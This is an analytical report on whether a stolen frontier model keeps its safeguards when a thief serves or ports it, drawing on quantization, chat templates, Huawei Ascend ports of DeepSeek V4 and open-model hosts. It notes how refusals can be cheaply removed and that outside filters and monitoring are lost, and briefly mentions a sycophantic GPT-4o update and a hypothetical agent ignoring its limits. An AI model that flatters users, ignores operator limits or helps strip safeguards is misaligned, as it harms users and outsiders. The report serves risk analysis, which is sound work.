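A thief might have only the weights, or might also have the developer's inference code, which is the part of the serving stack that runs the model. Either way, the thief may have to port the software, which means rewriting it for a different kind of chip.

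| Part of the system | Weights alone | Weights and inference code | After a port to other chips | Failure if it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and chat template | Missing | Probably included | Same as before the port | Unreadable text, broken tool calls or fewer refusals |
| Recommended settings | Missing | Partly included | Same as before the port | Repetitive text, unstable refusals, too much or too little reasoning |
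| Code for the chip | Missing | Included | Missing | Slow or corrupted output |
| Quantization recipe | Missing | Included if the developer serves a quantized model | May not suit the new chip | Refusals change in an unpredictable direction |
| Outside filters and monitoring | Missing | Mostly missing | Mostly missing | Nothing catches what the model fails to refuse |

A thief who had only the weights would easily notice some problems. Without the tokenizer, for example, the model's output would be a list of numbers that stand for unknown pieces of text. An error in the chat template is harder to spot without a correct version to compare it with. But thieves may rarely have only the weights, because anyone who can copy terabytes of them from a company's servers has probably also reached machines that hold some of the code.

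A thief who has the inference code can avoid most of the guesswork about formatting. The code doesn't provide the safeguards outside the model, because the classifiers may run on other servers and account monitoring depends on the company's staff and customer records. A thief has little reason to rebuild either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that even when a developer publishes filters with an open model, users can trivially disable them.

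The thief also misses every later correction. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A thief who had copied the faulty GPT-4o would have kept its faults, along with any template or sampling bugs that OpenAI fixed later.

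### Safeguards that come with the weights

Refusals and unlearning come with the weights, but a thief can remove the refusals, and 4-bit rounding can reverse the unlearning.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data may be a more durable safeguard. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about topics related to biological risk. A wrong template or a rounding error can't bring back facts that were never in the training data. But one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering seems to work less well on simple tendencies, such as toxicity, than on whole fields of science. A thief with the right data could also teach the model the missing knowledge, though this would take more effort than removing refusals.

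### The pressure to compress

A hypothetical frontier model with two trillion parameters would take up 4 TB at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. It would need at least 32 chips with 128 GB of memory each, the figure Epoch AI gives for Huawei's Ascend 950PR, to hold those weights.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | 128 GB chips needed | Memory left over on those chips | 96 GB chips needed |
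|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 TB | 32 | 96 GB | 42 |
| 8 | 2 TB | 16 | 48 GB | 21 |
| 4.5 | 1.125 TB | 9 | 27 GB | 12 |

The remaining memory has to hold the KV cache and everything else the software needs. A 128,000-token conversation takes about 43 GB of cache in a typical 70-billion-parameter model. If the larger model needed as much, nine chips would not have room for even one such conversation, and the operator would have to add chips or compress the cache too. Some newer designs need far less. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4, an open model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, reduces the cache 50-fold for a one-million-token conversation.

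The strength of this pressure depends on the thief. For a criminal group, needing 9 chips instead of 32 could decide whether it can run the model at all. A government with its own data centers could easily find 32 chips, but it would feel the pressure if it wanted many copies, because a thousand copies need 32,000 chips at 16 bits but 9,000 at 4.5.

Speed is another reason to compress a model. An eight-chip Huawei server can perform 12.48 quadrillion operations per second in the 4-bit format MXFP4, compared with 3.40 quadrillion at 16 bits. To reach the higher speed, an operator usually has to round the activations as well as the weights. Most published refusal tests used models with only their weights rounded, so the results may not apply to models compressed for maximum speed.

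A thief may also compress the weights before copying them, because a smaller file is easier to move. A thief who had only the compressed copy could not test it against the 16-bit original or use the original to repair it.

### Which number formats Huawei's chips support

US export controls limit China's access to Nvidia's chips, so Chinese companies have put a lot of work into running models on Huawei's Ascend line. This has made the move to Ascend the best-documented example of porting models away from Nvidia.

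The current generation is the Ascend 950. Huawei lists its supported formats as FP32, BF16, FP16, FP8, HiF8, MXFP8 and MXFP4. HiF8 is Huawei's own 8-bit format, and the company says its precision is close to 16-bit. Tom's Hardware notes that the older 910C did not support the 8-bit floating-point formats or MXFP4. In his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Huawei's Eric Xu announced a 4-bit format called HiF4 for the Ascend 960, due in late 2027.

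These lists matter because changing chips can force a change of format. For the two generations before the 950, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives instructions for running a separately quantized copy of the model, with both weights and activations at 8 bits. People who follow those instructions run a different build from the one DeepSeek released, so any refusal rate that DeepSeek measured for its own build may not apply to theirs.

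The choice of number format can also affect quality. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues found in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* that HiF4 avoids the accuracy collapse that occurs with 4-bit integers because it uses several levels of scaling. This result is only weak evidence about how the format affects refusals.

A model released in 4-bit form needs less conversion. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI trained to work with 4-bit integers. Moonshot reported all its benchmark results at that precision, so someone who runs the released file adds no further rounding. The same would be true of a stolen frontier model if the developer tested it at low precision and the thief took that version.

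Even a 4-bit file can need another conversion to run on a new chip. Kimi K2 Thinking stores its weights as evenly spaced integers, whereas MXFP4 values get further apart as they grow. With a scale of 2, MXFP4 can represent the magnitudes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, so a weight stored as 5 has to become 4 or 6. Nvidia's NVFP4 is not on Huawei's list either, and its finer scales do not convert exactly to the powers of two that MXFP4 requires. An operator can avoid this second rounding by expanding each weight to 16 bits before the multiplication, but then loses the speed of 4-bit arithmetic.

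The chips also vary. Xu announced that the 950DT, the version meant for generating replies, would have 144 GB of memory, but Huawei's current product pages list 96 GB. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950 with different core counts and amounts of memory, and suggest that Huawei sells them because only some of its chips meet the full specification. At 96 GB, the two-trillion-parameter model needs more chips, which adds to the pressure to compress it.

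### What happened when DeepSeek V4 moved between chips

DeepSeek V4 came out in April 2026. Its larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the official weights store the experts at 4 bits and the attention layers at 8. In the six weeks after the release, Shan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked how well V4 Pro ran on several kinds of chip.

The open programs vLLM and SGLang ran the official weights on Nvidia chips on the day of release. AMD's MI355X could not run those weights at first, so the testers had to use a version stored entirely at 8 bits. It produced one or two tokens per second for each user, which is slower than most people read. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had the model running more than 100 times as fast.

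Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had a more dangerous fault. Part of its code was written for models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, as V4 Flash does, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. At first the program stopped with an error message. Instead of adding support for the larger size, Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced the message. The program then ran without crashing, but it corrupted the model's activations and produced invalid text. Nobody noticed for about a week. Shan and colleagues traced the cause nine days after the release, and their fix waited a few more days for approval.

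Nvidia designs the chips, writes the program and had the model's published code to work from. A thief porting an unpublished model would have fewer advantages and nobody outside to report the fault. A fault this severe becomes obvious once somebody reads the output, but a subtler error of the same kind, which changed the activations only slightly, could go unnoticed for much longer.

Huawei's port went better. Its software ran V4 on release day, and part of DeepSeek's own service has used Ascend chips since then. TrendForce reports that several Chinese chipmakers supported the model immediately, whereas support for chips from companies other than Nvidia had typically lagged by months. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced on release day that it had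 adapted V4 Flash to more than eight kinds of chip.

Skilled teams can therefore port a model quickly, at least when its developer wants them to. A thief would have to do it without the developer's help. The South China Morning Post reports that Huawei credited V4's improved performance to close work with DeepSeek before the release. Shan and Patel argue that neither company could have done this alone, because Huawei has no leading AI lab and DeepSeek can't buy enough chips elsewhere.

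On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), this system already handles substantial customer traffic. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first token was only 277 milliseconds, partly because most of the input was already cached, and each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (Lian, 2026) adds that the machines used 950DT chips and that each chip earned 118 yuan per hour at off-peak prices.

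These figures show that Ascend chips can serve a capable model quickly and at commercial scale, but not whether V4.1 Flash gives the same answers or refuses as often on them as on Nvidia chips. No public test seems to compare a model's refusal rates on the two kinds of chip.

DeepSeek says it published the code to help other teams deploy models on Chinese chips. The code may also make it easier to port other models, including stolen ones, but code written for one architecture doesn't necessarily suit another. The TensorRT-LLM fault, for example, arose between two versions of the same model family.

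### Does accidental damage matter to a thief?

A thief who wants a model without refusals can remove them deliberately instead of relying on quantization errors. Arditi and colleagues devised an edit that does this for a few dollars, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, and that developers can only hope to make this harder. It therefore hardly matters to such a thief whether a bad template would remove 5% or 50% of the model's refusals.

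But some thieves would not care about refusals. A government might want the model for programming or translation and leave its safety training alone. Its own staff could still misuse the system, and copies could spread to people who run them without modifying them. The model's refusals would then be the only barrier to misuse, and an error in the chat template or quantization could weaken them.

A thief would probably also find and fix faults that make the model less capable. AMD's slow port and Nvidia's corrupted output both improved within weeks because users could see that something was wrong. The thief is much less likely to fix safety faults, because a quantized build can pass a quality check after losing many of its refusals, and a thief is unlikely to test for that.

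| Property | Does a thief want it? | Would a thief notice its loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers and working tool calls | Yes | Quickly |
| Obedience to the operator | Yes | Perhaps only after an incident |
| Honesty toward the operator | Yes | Only with careful testing |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Often not | Only if someone counts refusals |
| Honesty and restraint toward other people | Often not | Probably not |

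Obedience and honesty toward the operator are the most important exceptions to the argument that accidental damage adds little. Even a thief who wants no refusals wants the model to follow instructions and stay within limits. An agent that ignores its limits while working inside a network could damage the thief's systems or expose the operation. It could also harm outsiders, and no company would be monitoring it or able to shut it down.

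No study has tested whether compression or faulty serving makes a frontier model disobedient, so there is no evidence that such a failure is likely. The concern is how serious it would be. Deliberately removing refusals also has side effects, such as lower accuracy on TruthfulQA. A thief who removes refusals and quantizes the model combines two changes that the developer never tested together.

Accidental changes can also make a model refuse more, as in Kaya's 4-bit Llama build. But a thief would probably notice if the model refused useful work, and would then have a reason to remove its refusals altogether. Errors that increase refusals may therefore not last as long as errors that reduce them.

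### How bad serving affects the value of a theft

A stolen model may be worth much less if the thief can only run it slowly. At the speed V4 Pro first ran on AMD's chip, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take between 1.4 and 2.8 hours. At the speed DeepSeek reported for the smaller V4.1 Flash, the same amount would take 72 seconds. The slow system might still be useful for a few important problems, but not for running thousands of agents.

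*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. If training stops growing at roughly the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much computing power each time they run a model, stealing the weights saves only the cost of training a model at that level. That cost falls about fourfold each year, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $6 million to match two years later. Running the stolen model at the scale on which companies run leading models would cost the thief far more than that.

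The argument is weaker if training keeps growing too, because stealing the weights then saves the thief more. It also assumes large-scale use, but a spy agency that wants a few copies for breaking into computer networks may not care what each answer costs.

Selling access to a stolen model looks unattractive. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and economies of scale. A thief might be able to compete by selling access to a model the developer has not yet released, but Banerjee expects the developer would respond by releasing its best model. Slow or unreliable serving would make the thief even less competitive.

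Banerjee also thinks an attacker would learn little from the weights alone about how to build better models. A later RAND report treats that knowledge as a separate target for theft. It estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who takes the inference code as well as the weights gets a system that works more like the original and may also learn some of these methods.

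### Are open-model hosts a fair comparison?

Companies that host open models are the closest available comparison to a thief, because they also run weights that someone else trained. Their deployments have ignored reasoning settings, used the wrong sampling settings and broken tool calls. But a thief's situation differs in ways that could make such faults more or less common.

Hosts get a lot of help. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K2 Thinking recommends a temperature, a default system prompt and three serving programs, and it links to guides for deployment and tool calls. Kimi gives hosts early access to new models so they can check their systems before release. Its engineers also work with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and another serving program to fix faults in the programs themselves, and it plans to publish a ranking of hosts by accuracy. Hosts also hear from customers when something breaks.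 A thief has none of this support, so if hosts still make mistakes with it, a thief with similar skills would probably make more.

A state, however, could have more skill and time than a typical host. Hosts compete on price and speed, support many models and try to offer each one on its release day. A state could assign a large team to one model for months and check the faster version against a slow, full-precision one. It would also serve fewer users, so it could avoid some shortcuts that cause errors. If it had stolen the inference code and could obtain the same chips as the developer, it might make fewer serving errors than a typical host.

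The faults seen at hosts are better evidence of what kinds of faults a thief would face than of how often they would occur. They reveal least about safety, because few comparisons of hosts measure it. An unpublished frontier model may also have an architecture that no open-source serving software supports, a problem hosts rarely face.

A developer could get better evidence by running its own model's weights at 4 bits, with a plausible but wrong template and without outside filters, and then measuring refusals, honesty and obedience. Casper and colleagues call for tests of how open models behave after deliberate tampering, and a developer could add these accidental changes to those tests. No leading developer appears to have published such results.
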